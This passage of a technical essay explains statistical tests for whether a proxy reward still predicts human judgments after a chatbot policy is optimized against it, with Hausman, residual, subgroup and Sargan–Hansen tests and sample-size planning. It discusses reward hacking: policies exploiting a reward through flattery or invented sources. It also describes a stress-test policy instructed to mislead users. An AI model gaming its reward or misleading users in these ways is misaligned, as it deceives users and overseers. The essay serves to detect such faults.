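Many outcomes take weeks or months to appear, and the delay introduces new errors into c, including errors from dropout. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied after a month, but 80 percent of the satisfied users answer the follow-up survey and only 40 percent of the others do. Then 75 percent of those who answer will be satisfied. If the optimized policy drives more dissatisfied users away than the starting policy did, the survey will overstate its improvement.

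People's preferences can also change before the second rating. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for a month may have come to expect flattery, in which case the policy has influenced the later judgment too. Some changes in ratings may not reflect preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of behavioral research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the context. Having some people rate the same answer twice, with no new information, shows how much ratings drift on their own.

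Outside causes add to the problem. A shopper may regret buying a television because its price fell the following week. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop on long experiments attended by 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It mentions seasonal effects, novelty that wears off, the arrival of new users, and products that change during the experiment. Developers can deal with many of these by randomly assigning users to the starting and optimized policies during the same weeks and freezing both policies. A price cut then affects both groups alike.

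The workshop's evidence suggests that waiting is often unnecessary. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, results at two weeks and at two months led to the same launch decision 95 percent of the time. But participants said that reversals are more common when a change affects content quality, and those cases matter most for a reward shaped by people's first impressions. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

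A company might try to avoid waiting for later ratings by using past experiments to predict them from early ones. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a simple regression of long-run effects on short-run effects gives a biased answer, because the two have correlated measurement errors. Suppose a company randomly splits the users of one unchanged chatbot into two groups, many times over. There is no real effect to find, but a group that happens to contain more cheerful people will give higher ratings both today and next month. If individuals' early and late ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the early and late differences between groups will have the same correlation across the splits. An analyst could mistake this for evidence that improving early ratings improves later ones.

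One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then take the early ratings from one half and the later ratings from the other. Chance differences in one half are then unrelated to those in the other. Larger experiments also help because they make real effects easier to distinguish from chance. Neither removes a bias that all users share, so if everyone likes flattery, both halves will overrate it.

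### What dependent judges can still establish

When developers can't rule out shared errors, they may still be able to bound the true quality. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies several AI judges that label each item yes or no and whose errors may depend on each other in any way. With no outside information about accuracy, the true share of positive items could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the judges might all be responding to something unrelated to the truth, and their answers would then look the same whatever the true share was. Assuming that positive items get at least as many yes votes as negative ones does not help, because the two could still get equal numbers of votes.

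Outside checks of accuracy do help. Let w be the share of answers that a judge approves. Suppose careful checks show that the judge approves at least a share h of the good answers and rejects at least a share k of the bad ones. Then the true share of good answers, θ, must satisfy:

(w + k − 1)/k ≤ θ ≤ w/h

The upper limit holds because the judge approves at least a fraction h of the good answers, so w is at least hθ. The lower limit holds because the judge approves at most a fraction 1 − k of the bad ones. This reasoning works for human judges too.

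In their example, three AI judges labeled 1,000 chatbot responses as toxic or not, and experts had found that 65.0 percent were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2 percent. With cautious estimates of its accuracy (h = 0.755 and k = 0.823), the limits on the toxic share are 46.8 and 74.4 percent. The other two judges were less accurate and did not narrow this range. Recording only the number of votes per response, and not which judge cast them, widened the range, so developers should store each judge's verdicts separately.

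These limits can change the conclusion in the running example. Suppose the scores predict 70 percent approval from experts with unlimited time, while the 64 percent approval came from a new panel of ordinary raters. If checks show that the raters approve at least 90 percent of what the experts would approve and reject at least 80 percent of the rest, expert approval lies between 55 and 71 percent. That range includes 70 percent, so the reward may be right. If both rates are at least 95 percent, the range is 62 to 67 percent, and the raters' errors alone can't explain the gap. Sampling error would widen both ranges.

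The accuracy checks need to use the optimized policy's outputs. In Wen and colleagues' first reading setting, evaluators rejected 59 percent of wrong answers before the policy was optimized but only 35 percent afterward, so limits based on the earlier figure would have been wrong.

### A protocol for collecting the judgments

The judges should have had no role in producing the training labels, and they should know enough to find mistakes in the answers. The same people should judge both policies, with outputs assigned to them at random. Wen and colleagues gave recruits ten practice items, then kept 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers, removing people who agreed with the model blindly, worked carelessly or cheated. Developers should fix the rules for removing judges before they see any results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority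 verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, so choosing whom to remove after seeing the results could decide the outcome of the test.

Judges need evidence that the reward did not use, such as the source text, a working copy of the program or the result of following the advice. In one test in *OSReward* (2026), AI judges decided whether an agent had completed a task on a computer, and 88 percent of their errors were wrongful approvals. On tasks longer than 16 steps, the rate of wrongful approval rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the agent had finished. Human judges with the same screenshots would lack the same information.

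Giving every judge unlimited time is expensive. A cheaper approach is to send a random subset of both policies' outputs to experts who can take as long as they need. For each policy, the panel's average minus the experts' average estimates the panel's error. The change in that error between the policies estimates c directly, provided that the experts themselves are not misled.

**Blinding.** Judges should not know an output's score or which policy wrote it, and the two policies' outputs should appear in random order. As in Wen and colleagues' study, no judge should see the same question twice, since the first answer may help them judge the second. A distinctive style can still reveal which policy wrote an output, so developers can check by asking judges at the end to guess the policy behind each one.

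The judged outputs should be a random sample of what the optimized policy produces on prompts chosen in advance. Examples taken from user complaints, or striking cases picked by a researcher, will not give the right average. Developers can oversample a group of interest if they reweight the results. For example, if outputs with scores in the top tenth make up half the sample, each of them should get a weight of 0.2 and each of the others 1.8. Wen and colleagues also oversampled some kinds of questions and reweighted the results.

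At least two people should independently judge some of the outputs, because with only one rating per output, the spread of the residuals mixes the rater's noise with the reward's error. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single reference judgment looks exactly like an error shared by all the AI judges being tested. If two references have independent errors, the covariance between their sets of residuals excludes this noise. Independence is more credible when the references are of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

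Agreement between raters does not show that they are right, or that the reward tracks what they value. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used repeated ratings to predict how much people would gain from mild optimization of a proxy. A prediction based on rater reliability alone assumes that the proxy's error is unrelated to quality. If quality has a variance of 1 and its covariance with the error is −0.5, the proxy's covariance with quality is 0.5, half of what that prediction assumes. In their experiments, predictions based on a direct measurement of the relationship between proxy and ratings were more accurate.

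An AI judge may replace human judges only if people have checked it on the optimized policy's outputs. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examined solutions to math problems that an automatic checker had approved. Human experts found that 28 percent of the solutions were wrong in the group where the model had needed the fewest attempts, and 49 percent were wrong in the group where it had needed the most. AI judges underestimated these rates.

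Even if a checker's error rate stays fixed, the share of its approved solutions that are wrong rises as problems get harder. Suppose it approves all correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 2 percent of the approved solutions are wrong. If the model solves it only 2 percent of the time, about half are wrong. A checker that looks accurate on easy problems can therefore approve many wrong solutions on the problems where the model has searched hardest.

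*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) likewise cautions that replacing unreliable human raters with AI judges introduces other weaknesses. Using a panel of AI judges does not remove an error that all its members share. Developers who need thousands of cheap judgments can use an AI judge for most of them and have people judge a random subset to correct the AI judge's average for each policy. Without that subset, a mean residual of zero shows only that the proxy reward and the AI judge agree on average.

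## Computing the test statistic

Once developers have collected the judgments, they have two estimates of the optimized policy's average quality. One is the average of the calibrated scores f(S), which they can compute for thousands of outputs. The other is the average of the judgments Y, which they may have for only a few hundred. The test statistic is the difference between these estimates divided by the standard error of that difference. The standard error is harder to compute than the difference because the two estimates partly depend on the same outputs.

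### Hausman's comparison of two estimates

Hausman's test compares an efficient estimate with a robust one. If the null hypothesis is true, the efficient estimate is unbiased and has the smallest possible variance, but it is biased if the hypothesis is false. The robust estimate is noisier but unbiased either way.

Suppose an economist uses a survey that follows the same workers for several years to estimate how training affects wages. A random effects estimate compares workers both with one another and with themselves in earlier years. It is efficient if unmeasured traits such as ambition are unrelated to training, and biased otherwise. A fixed effects estimate uses only the changes in each worker's wages, so lasting traits cannot bias it, but it discards much of the data. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that ambitious workers get more (or less) training. In one of Hausman's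 examples, the test decisively rejected a widely used kind of random effects model.

Call the efficient estimate A, the robust estimate B, and the gap q = B − A. The variance of a difference normally depends on the covariance of its parts, which can be awkward to calculate. Hausman showed that when the null hypothesis is true, it simplifies to:

Var(q) = Var(B) − Var(A)

This holds because an efficient estimate cannot be correlated with q. Suppose it were, with covariance C. Under the null hypothesis q averages zero, so adding any multiple r of q to A gives another unbiased estimate, with variance:

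Var(A + rq) = Var(A) + 2rC + r²Var(q)

If r is small and has the opposite sign to C, the middle term is negative and outweighs the last one. The new estimate would then have a smaller variance than A, which is impossible because A has the smallest. So C must be zero. Since B = A + q, it follows that Var(B) = Var(A) + Var(q), and rearranging gives Hausman's result.

The test statistic is the squared gap divided by its variance:

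H = (B − A)² / (Var(B) − Var(A))

In large samples, H follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the null hypothesis is true. This is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, so the 5 percent threshold is 1.96², or 3.84. When each estimate contains several numbers, covariance matrices replace the variances.

Hausman compared this with an earlier suggestion by the econometrician Denis Sargan to check whether A falls outside the confidence interval around B. That interval's width is proportional to the square root of Var(B), so the interval is wider than necessary because A and B share some of their random error.

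Analysts have to estimate both variances, and the estimated difference can be negative. The manual for Stata's *hausman* command, a common implementation of the test, recommends options that make this much less likely when comparing fixed and random effects.

### Applying the comparison to a reward

For a reward, A is the mean of f(S) over all N scored outputs, and B is the mean of Y over the n outputs that people judged. Suppose N = 5,000 and the judged outputs are a random sample of n = 200 from these. Ratings run from 0 to 1 and have a variance of 0.09, and the residuals Y − f(S) have a variance of 0.0625. This example treats f as known exactly, but a bootstrap can account for the error in fitting it.

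If f gives the correct expected rating at every score, the residuals are uncorrelated with f(S). The variance of f(S) is then 0.09 − 0.0625 = 0.0275, and:

- Var(B) = 0.09/200 = 0.00045
- Var(A) = 0.0275/5,000 = 0.0000055
- standard error of q = √(0.00045 − 0.0000055) ≈ 0.021

A gap of 0.04 would be 1.9 standard errors, just too small to reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

Hausman's shortcut assumes that f is right at every score, but the null hypothesis here requires only that f be right on average. If the residuals are correlated with f(S), A is no longer efficient and the shortcut is not exact. With 5,000 scores the error is negligible, because almost all the variance comes from the 200 judgments.

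### The residual test

The comparison above is noisier than it needs to be because the 200 judged answers may happen to be better or worse than the other 4,800, which creates a gap even if f is right. We can estimate part of this difference from the scores. If f(S) averages 0.02 higher on the judged answers than on the full set, their ratings should be about 0.02 higher too.

The gap therefore has two parts:

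mean of Y over n − mean of f(S) over N = (mean of Y − f(S) over n) + (mean of f(S) over n − mean of f(S) over N)

The second part contains no judgments, so it carries no information about whether the scores still predict them. It adds 0.0275 × (1/200 − 1/5,000), or about 0.00013, to the variance. Dropping it leaves the mean residual, and the statistic becomes:

t = mean of Y − f(S) / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the residuals. The standard error is √(0.0625/200), or about 0.018, so a gap of 0.04 is now 2.3 standard errors, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis. Comparing the two averages would require about 283 judgments for the same precision.

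Hausman's formula also gives the residual test when both averages cover the same 200 outputs, since 0.09/200 − 0.0275/200 = 0.0625/200. Leaving out the other 4,800 scores makes the test more sensitive. Those scores make A more precise, but they also reduce the random error that A and B share, so less error cancels in the gap between them.

The other scores still help estimate the policy's average quality. Landesberg and Narayan add the mean residual from the judged outputs to the mean of f(S) over all outputs. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same logic for AI-labeled data, where the labels give a precise but biased estimate on the full sample, and researchers subtract the bias they measure on a hand-labeled subset. With the figures above, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.018, compared with 0.021 for the judgments alone.

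Heavy optimization could make the score such a poor guide to quality that the residual test loses its advantage. When a one-point rise in f(S) goes with less than half a point of extra quality among the optimized policy's outputs, the residuals vary more than the ratings do. Developers should still choose the test before seeing the result, since running both and reporting whichever rejects would raise the false-alarm rate.

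Measuring the standard deviation s around the residuals' own mean, rather than around the zero mean assumed by the null hypothesis, keeps a nonzero mean from inflating s. If the true mean is −0.31 and the variance is 0.0625, measuring around zero gives a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.25, which shrinks the test statistic by more than a third. *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests* (Woutersen and Hausman, 2018) makes Hausman's original test more powerful with a different change to the variance estimate, which imposes the restrictions of both the null and the alternative hypotheses.

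Developers should report the mean residual and its standard error, not only whether the test rejected. Hausman recommends a similar form of his own test, in which a single coefficient should be zero, because it distinguishes a precise estimate near zero from an imprecise one when the test does not reject. A mean residual of −0.005 with a standard error of 0.005 is little evidence against the reward. With a mean residual of −0.03 and a standard error of 0.04, the test also fails to reject, but only because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a serious fault.

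### Landesberg and Narayan's transport test

Landesberg and Narayan call the residual test a "mean transport test", because it checks whether a calibration fitted on one policy carries over to another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect reference ratings for a sample of the base policy's answers.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the rating from the AI judge's score and the answer's length, then rank the answers by this prediction.
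3. Fit the ratings to the ranks with isotonic regression, which finds the step function that never falls and has the smallest squared error. If three answers in rank order have ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the method merges the last two and predicts 0.45 for both.
4. Collect reference ratings for a sample of each other policy's answers, subtract the predictions, and run a one-sample t-test on the residuals.

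They divide the rated answers into five groups by prompt and predict each group's ratings with a curve fitted on the other four, so that no rating helps predict itself. They suggest 50 to 200 ratings per policy for the test, and a stricter threshold when testing several policies.

Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with instructions to imagine parallel universes and pick the most helpful response, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to confuse and mislead users. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The reference ratings came from GPT-5, not people, and GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as the judge.

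The researchers tested four policies, so they divided the usual 0.05 threshold by four and rejected the null hypothesis only if p was below 0.0125. The reseeded model, the parallel-universes version and the larger model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.001).

That is a large error. The researchers estimated a corrected quality of about 0.48 for the unhelpful policy and about 0.75 for the others, and concluded that the ranking was still valid. But a corrected value of 0.48 and a bias of −0.31 imply an uncorrected value of about 0.79, which would have put the unhelpful policy first. If so, the ranking was valid only because of the correction.

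The experiment shows that the procedure can detect a gross failure. It provides weaker evidence about misspecification as people would judge it, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same company and followed identical grading instructions, so they may share errors. The five policies also had not trained on the judge's scores. A policy told to mislead users is a useful stress test, but one that has learned to exploit a reward may fail more subtly.

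A second experiment used programming problems, with unit tests (automatic checks that a program either passes or fails) as the reference. GPT-4o wrote the base policy's programs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini estimated each program's chance of passing. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), so its calibrated estimates were 6.5 points too high on average. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this error to self-judging and advise against it unless developers also run the transport test.

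The pass rates suggest another explanation, which is that the judge can barely tell working code from broken code. GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini's passed 80.9 percent, but the calibrated scores predicted the same pass rate for both models and so missed the entire 6.5-point decline. A policy that wrote deliberately buggy code passed only 56.0 percent of the time, but its mean residual of −0.280 implies a prediction of 84 percent. Such a poor judge would produce this pattern for any weaker model, whether or not it was judging its own programs. The two policies that passed the test had pass rates within 0.2 points of the base policy's, so they would probably have passed even with a useless judge. Scoring the same programs with a second judge would help to separate self-preference from poor judgment.

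An optimized policy's answers may also score higher than any in the calibration sample. Isotonic regression predicts the same quality for every score above that of the highest-scoring rated answer, so the residual mixes this error with any fault in the reward. Landesberg and Narayan raise a warning when more than 5 percent of scores fall outside the calibrated range and the curve is flat at its ends, and they recommend collecting ratings for the missing region. Developers can generate many answers per prompt from the starting policy and judge the highest-scoring ones, since selecting answers by score does not change how scores relate to quality within a prompt.

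### Score bins and subgroups

To catch errors that cancel out overall, developers can test more than one average. If f gives the correct expected rating for every kind of output, the residual will average zero even after multiplication by any feature h of the output or its prompt:

mean of (Y − f(S)) × h = 0

Setting h = 1 for every output gives the residual test. Setting h = 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others tests the medical subgroup. If h is an answer's length minus the average length, the condition fails when the score increasingly overrates answers as they get longer. Econometricians call such conditions conditional moment restrictions. *Maximum Likelihood Specification Testing and Conditional Moment Tests* (Newey, 1985) showed that testing them is particularly useful when the data include variables determined outside the model. A prompt's topic is a natural candidate, since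 the chatbot does not choose it.

For groups that do not overlap, the joint statistic is the sum of the squared t-statistics:

J = t₁² + t₂² + … + t_K²

Under the null hypothesis, J follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. In the earlier example, scores are ten points too high for 100 medical questions and ten points too low for 100 coding questions. With a residual standard deviation of 0.25, each group's standard error is 0.025, so the t-statistics are −4 and +4. J is then 32, far above the 5 percent threshold of 5.99 for two groups.

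Score bins work in the same way. *Diagnostic testing and evaluation of maximum likelihood models* (Tauchen, 1985) develops a single theory that covers both moment tests and Pearson's goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the number of cases in each bin with the number expected. With yes-or-no judgments, developers can therefore count the approved answers in each score bin and compare the count with the number f predicts.

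Using many groups makes the test less likely to detect a fault that affects all of them equally. With 200 judgments and a uniform gap of 0.05, the residual test rejects about 80 percent of the time, while a joint test of ten equal bins rejects a little over 40 percent of the time. Small groups can also contain very few informative cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* gives an example in which 13 percent of job postings are relevant and an AI system labeling them misses 55 percent of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain about 18 misses, spread over ten groups, and the precision of the correction depends on those few misses.

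A rejection means that at least one group's mean residual is not zero, but the joint statistic does not identify which group. The rejection may also be due to a badly chosen curve f. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) notes that tests of this family can reject because of an incorrect functional form or poor estimates of other quantities in the model. For example, if quality levels off at high scores and developers fit a straight line, the top score band will have a negative mean residual even before training. They can check by running the bin test on new outputs from the starting policy, and should refit f if it fails that test.

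### Two or more independent judgments

Suppose two panels separately rate the same 200 outputs. The mean of f(S) and the two panels' mean ratings then give three estimates of the policy's average quality. One estimate is enough to determine that quality, so the other two can be used to check it. Econometricians call these extra conditions overidentifying restrictions.

Sargan introduced a test of such restrictions in 1958, and *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators* (Hansen, 1982) developed the general framework behind its modern form. The method finds the value of the unknown that comes closest to satisfying all the conditions, giving more weight to the more precise ones and allowing for correlations between them. The Sargan–Hansen statistic, J, measures how far that value is from satisfying them all. Its degrees of freedom are the number of conditions minus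 the number of unknowns, here 3 − 1 = 2. With a single panel there is one degree of freedom, and J is the square of the t-statistic from the residual test.

For two panels, J depends on the two mean residuals, their variances and their covariance. Suppose each panel's residuals have a variance of 0.0625, and the covariance between the two panels' residuals is 0.04 because both panels notice qualities that the score doesn't measure.

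| Mean residual, panel 1 | Mean residual, panel 2 | J (threshold 5.99) | Gap between panels, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 9.8 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 13.6 | 3.3 |

The test rejects in both cases. In the first, the panels agree with each other but not with the reward. In the second, the reward agrees with panel 2, and panel 1 differs from both. J is larger in the second case because two panels rating the same outputs should agree closely. Developers should therefore compare the panels directly and resolve any difference before concluding that the reward is misspecified. If one panel is simply stricter than the other, fitting a separate f to each panel's ratings of the starting policy removes the difference.

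The test is most common with instrumental variables, which economists use to isolate the effect of one thing on another. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) explains that a rejection in that setting suggests at least one instrument is invalid. Similarly, a rejection for a reward means that at least one of the score-based and human estimates is wrong.

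A rejection is easier to interpret when one of the measurements is correct by definition. For example, political scientists often use a classifier's predictions, such as whether a Reddit comment is uncivil, in place of hand labels. To check the predictions, Fong and Tyler (2020), in *Online Appendix for Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*, take a hand-labeled sample, regress the outcome on the hand labels, and test whether the predictions are correlated with the residuals. The conditions involving the hand labels hold by construction, so a rejection counts against the predictions. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) recommends this test, among others, because the right correction depends on whether a classifier's errors are systematic. In a test of a reward, no panel is correct by construction, so we have to assume instead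 that training has not changed the judges' average error.

Several imperfect judges can sometimes provide a test even when none of them is a trusted reference. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true label and observed features of the text. If three judges label similar answers good or bad, there are eight possible patterns of labels and therefore seven independent proportions. The model also has seven unknowns, so there is nothing left to test: the true share of good answers, and each judge's approval rates for good and bad ones. Four judges give 15 independent proportions and nine unknowns, which leaves six restrictions to test. One of the four could be the proxy reward, with its score converted to a good or bad label.

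A rejection in this setting means the errors are not independent in the assumed way. Four judges who all respond to charm but otherwise make independent mistakes would still pass, so passing does not prove that the errors are independent in that way.

Chen and Santos (2018) prove in *Overidentification in Regular Models* that, in a broad class of models, tests that can detect small departures exist exactly when the model's assumptions also permit more efficient estimates of some quantity. With 200 judgments and no assumption about the scores, there is nothing to test. Assuming that f still holds reduces the standard error of average quality from 0.021 to about 0.002, and the judgments can then refute that assumption.

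### Testing the form of the preference model

Hausman's method can also check the formula that developers use to fit a reward model to people's choices. That formula is the two-option case of the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its score. Under this model, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives.

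Suppose people are evenly split between a careful answer and a flattering one. Developers then add a second flattering answer that is almost identical to the first. The model predicts that each answer will get a third of the choices. More plausibly, the careful answer keeps its half and the flattering ones get a quarter each. The odds of choosing the careful answer over the first flattering one would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so a reward model fitted to the new choices would score the careful answer 0.69 points higher instead of scoring the two equally.

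Hausman and McFadden (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, used this property to build a test. Analysts estimate the model once from choices among all the options and again from choices among a subset. If the logit form is correct, the two sets of estimates should agree and the first is efficient, so Hausman's formula applies. Their second group of tests compares the logit with a more general model in which similar options may compete more closely.

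Developers can run such a test on their training preferences if labelers chose among three or more answers. A rejection means the fitted scores depend partly on which alternatives the labelers saw. The test uses no held-out judgments, so it cannot detect a consistent preference for flattery.

| Test | Data needed | Null hypothesis | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman's comparison of averages | Scores for many outputs, judgments for some | The mean of f(S) and the mean of Y estimate the same average quality | A net error in predicted quality, usually less sharply than the residual test |
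| Residual test | A score and a judgment for each output in the sample | The mean of Y − f(S) is zero | A net error in predicted quality |
| Bins and subgroups | The same, with groups chosen in advance | The mean residual is zero in every group | Errors that cancel out in the overall average |
| Sargan–Hansen test | Scores and at least two judgments per output | The reward and all the panels imply the same average quality | Disagreement among them, without identifying which is wrong |
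| Independence test (Egami and Shin) | At least four yes-or-no judgments per output | The judges' errors are independent, given the true label and observed features | Some kinds of shared error |
| Logit test (McFadden and Hausman) | Choices among three or more answers | The odds between two answers do not depend on the alternatives | A wrong formula for turning choices into scores |

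## How many judgments are needed and which faults are missed

The number of judgments a residual test needs depends on the size of the gap developers want to detect and how much the residuals vary between outputs. A large fault shows up in a dozen judgments, while a small or rare one can take thousands. Some faults leave the average residual unchanged, so the test will miss them however many judgments developers collect.

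### Sample size for the residual test

Let g be the true mean residual. As before, s is the standard deviation of the residuals, n is the number of judgments, and a two-sided 5 percent test rejects when the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors (s/√n) from zero. The observed mean varies around g in a bell curve, and 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. For 80 percent power, g must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84, or about 2.80, standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives:

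n = 7.85 × s²/g²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of judgments. Raising the power to 90 percent changes 7.85 to 10.5.

For several policies, Landesberg and Narayan used a stricter threshold, 5 percent divided by the number of tests. This Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm across the tests. With four policies, each test rejects only beyond 2.50 standard errors, and the sample-size multiplier rises from 7.85 to 11.15. The table uses a residual standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

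| Gap to detect | Judgments, one policy | Judgments per policy, four policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 196 | 279 |
| 0.02 | 1,230 | 1,740 |
| 0.01 | 4,910 | 6,970 |

If the residuals varied this much in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, 50 labels per policy, the low end of their advice, would be enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.10, and 200 labels, the high end, would be enough for a gap of 0.05. Correcting for four policies raises these gaps to about 0.12 and 0.06. Their deliberately unhelpful policy had a gap of 0.31, which would have shown up in about a dozen labels.

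An audit with 200 labels is not enough for finer comparisons. Landesberg and Narayan also provide a planning chart for detecting differences between policies as small as 0.02, but the audit would detect a bias of that size only about 20 percent of the time. A developer who followed both pieces of advice could announce an improvement of 0.02 after an audit that would probably miss an equally large bias.

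The formula treats the calibration function f as exact. If developers fitted f on m judgments of the starting policy, and the two policies' scores have similar distributions, the variance of the mean residual is roughly s²(1/n + 1/m). Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 244 new judgments if m is 1,000, and 385 if m is 400. If m is below 196, no number of new judgments is enough. Even more judgments are needed when the optimized policy's scores fall in a range with few calibration judgments. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, where 50 of 1,000 answers had reference ratings, error in the fitted calibration function accounted for about 90 percent of the variance of the quality estimates.

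Developers also need a value for s before they can plan. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a large first batch in any new domain, such as 2,000 answers with ratings for a quarter of them. Yes-or-no verdicts vary more than graded ratings. If f predicts 70 percent approval for every answer, the residual variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 660 verdicts.

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to judge more outputs once than fewer outputs twice. Suppose the residual variance is 0.0625, of which 0.0225 is rater noise. Judging 196 outputs once gives a standard error of 0.018, while judging 98 outputs twice gives 0.023. It is still worth rating a subset twice to measure the noise.

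### Rare faults and targeted sampling

Suppose the proxy overrates 1 percent of outputs by 0.8, perhaps because the chatbot invents a source in those answers and the reward model gives it full credit. The mean residual is then only −0.008, and the fault raises the residual variance by about 0.0063, to 0.0688. Detecting the fault with a random sample takes 7.85 × 0.0688/0.008², or about 8,400 judgments.

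Suppose all the faulty outputs are in the top 5 percent of proxy scores, which is plausible for a trick that raises the score. One output in five in that group is then faulty, so the group's mean residual is −0.16. The residual variance is also higher, at 0.165, but the formula requires only about 50 judgments from the group.

Sampling the top group saves judgments only if the evaluator has guessed correctly that the faults are concentrated there. If only half of them are in the top group, it takes about 150 judgments from that group. If they are spread evenly across all scores, sampling the top group takes as many judgments as sampling from all scores.

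To describe all the outputs, developers have to reweight a targeted sample, counting each judged output in proportion to one over its probability of selection. Suppose developers have 10,000 outputs and judge 50 of the 500 with the highest scores and 150 of the other 9,500. Each judgment from the top group stands for 10 outputs, and each of the others stands for about 63. If the sample reflects the true rates, the unweighted mean residual is −0.04, five times too large, while the weighted mean is:

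0.05 × (−0.16) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.008

The weighted mean has a standard error of about 0.020, which is too large to reveal the fault, so developers have to test the top group separately. Targeting makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise, since a simple random sample of 200 would have had a standard error of 0.019. But every output needs some chance of selection, because if developers judge only the top group, no weights can recover the average for the rest.

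### Local power and the faults that Hausman's test misses

Hausman describes power with a noncentrality parameter, which is the squared expected gap between the two estimates divided by the variance of that gap. For the residual test it is:

δ² = n × g²/s²

Power is 80 percent when δ² is 7.85, so setting δ² to that value and solving for n gives the sample-size formula. Hausman advises choosing a robust estimate that would differ greatly from the efficient one if the suspected fault existed, while keeping the variance of the difference small. If hurried raters notice only half of the overrating that careful raters would, the gap is half as large and developers need four times as many judgments. Careful raters are then better value unless they cost more than four times as much or their ratings are noisier.

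Local power is a test's power against faults that shrink as the sample grows. With enough data, any reasonable test detects a fixed gap almost every time, so theorists compare tests in large samples by letting the gap shrink, usually in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps δ² constant. Hausman calculated local power for his test in the 1978 journal version of his paper.

Such calculations can mislead even in fairly large samples. McFadden and Hausman compared tests of the logit model in an example with 1,000 observations. Three classical tests that are equivalent in theory differed markedly in power, and one Hausman-type test did about as well as the best of them. A developer can check a planned test by simulation. This involves adding a plausible fault to some of the residuals from a pilot sample, running the test on many random samples of those residuals, and counting the rejections.

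Local power also depends on the kind of fault. Holly (1982), in *A Remark on Hausman's Specification Test*, derived Hausman's test from maximum likelihood and compared its power with that of conventional tests. Davidson and MacKinnon (1987), in *Testing for Consistency Using Artificial Regressions*, explain when the two kinds of test are equivalent. A conventional test checks whether a set of restrictions on the model is true, while Hausman's checks whether imposing them biases the estimates of interest. Apart from some technical exceptions, the tests coincide if there are no more restrictions than estimates. If there are more, Hausman's test can miss some departures from the model.

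For example, suppose an economist estimates how much a year of schooling raises wages, but leaves out ability and work experience. If able people stay in school longer, omitting ability makes the estimate too high. If people with more experience left school earlier, omitting experience makes it too low. When the two biases cancel, the estimate is right by accident. Hausman's test compares only the schooling estimates with and without the omitted variables, so it then rejects no more often than its false-alarm rate. A conventional test of the two restrictions, that neither ability nor experience affects wages, would easily reject them.

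Davidson and MacKinnon see this narrowness as an advantage, because a fault in a model often matters little if it leaves the estimates unchanged. The narrowness may not trouble an economist who cares only about the return to schooling, but it should trouble one who wants to predict the wages of experienced workers.

### Opposite errors in two subgroups

The residual test misses the same kind of fault because it estimates only the average error. When errors on medical answers cancel errors on coding answers, the average is near zero and the test detects neither fault.

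Davidson and MacKinnon show that a broader test, such as the joint test of both groups, has a noncentrality parameter at least as large as a narrower test's, but it needs a higher threshold because it checks more conditions. The table shows the result for 200 judgments, 100 from each group, with a residual standard deviation of 0.25 within each group.

| Mean residual, medical | Mean residual, coding | Power of residual test | Power of joint test |
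|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 81% | 72% |
| −0.10 | 0 | 81% | 96% |
| −0.10 | +0.10 | 5% | over 99% |

The joint test loses a little power when the fault is uniform across groups but gains a lot when the fault varies between them. With only two groups, it seems worth using unless developers have strong reasons to expect a uniform fault. It helps only with groups that somebody thought to define, so splitting the answers into medical and coding will not reveal errors that cancel between polite and blunt users.

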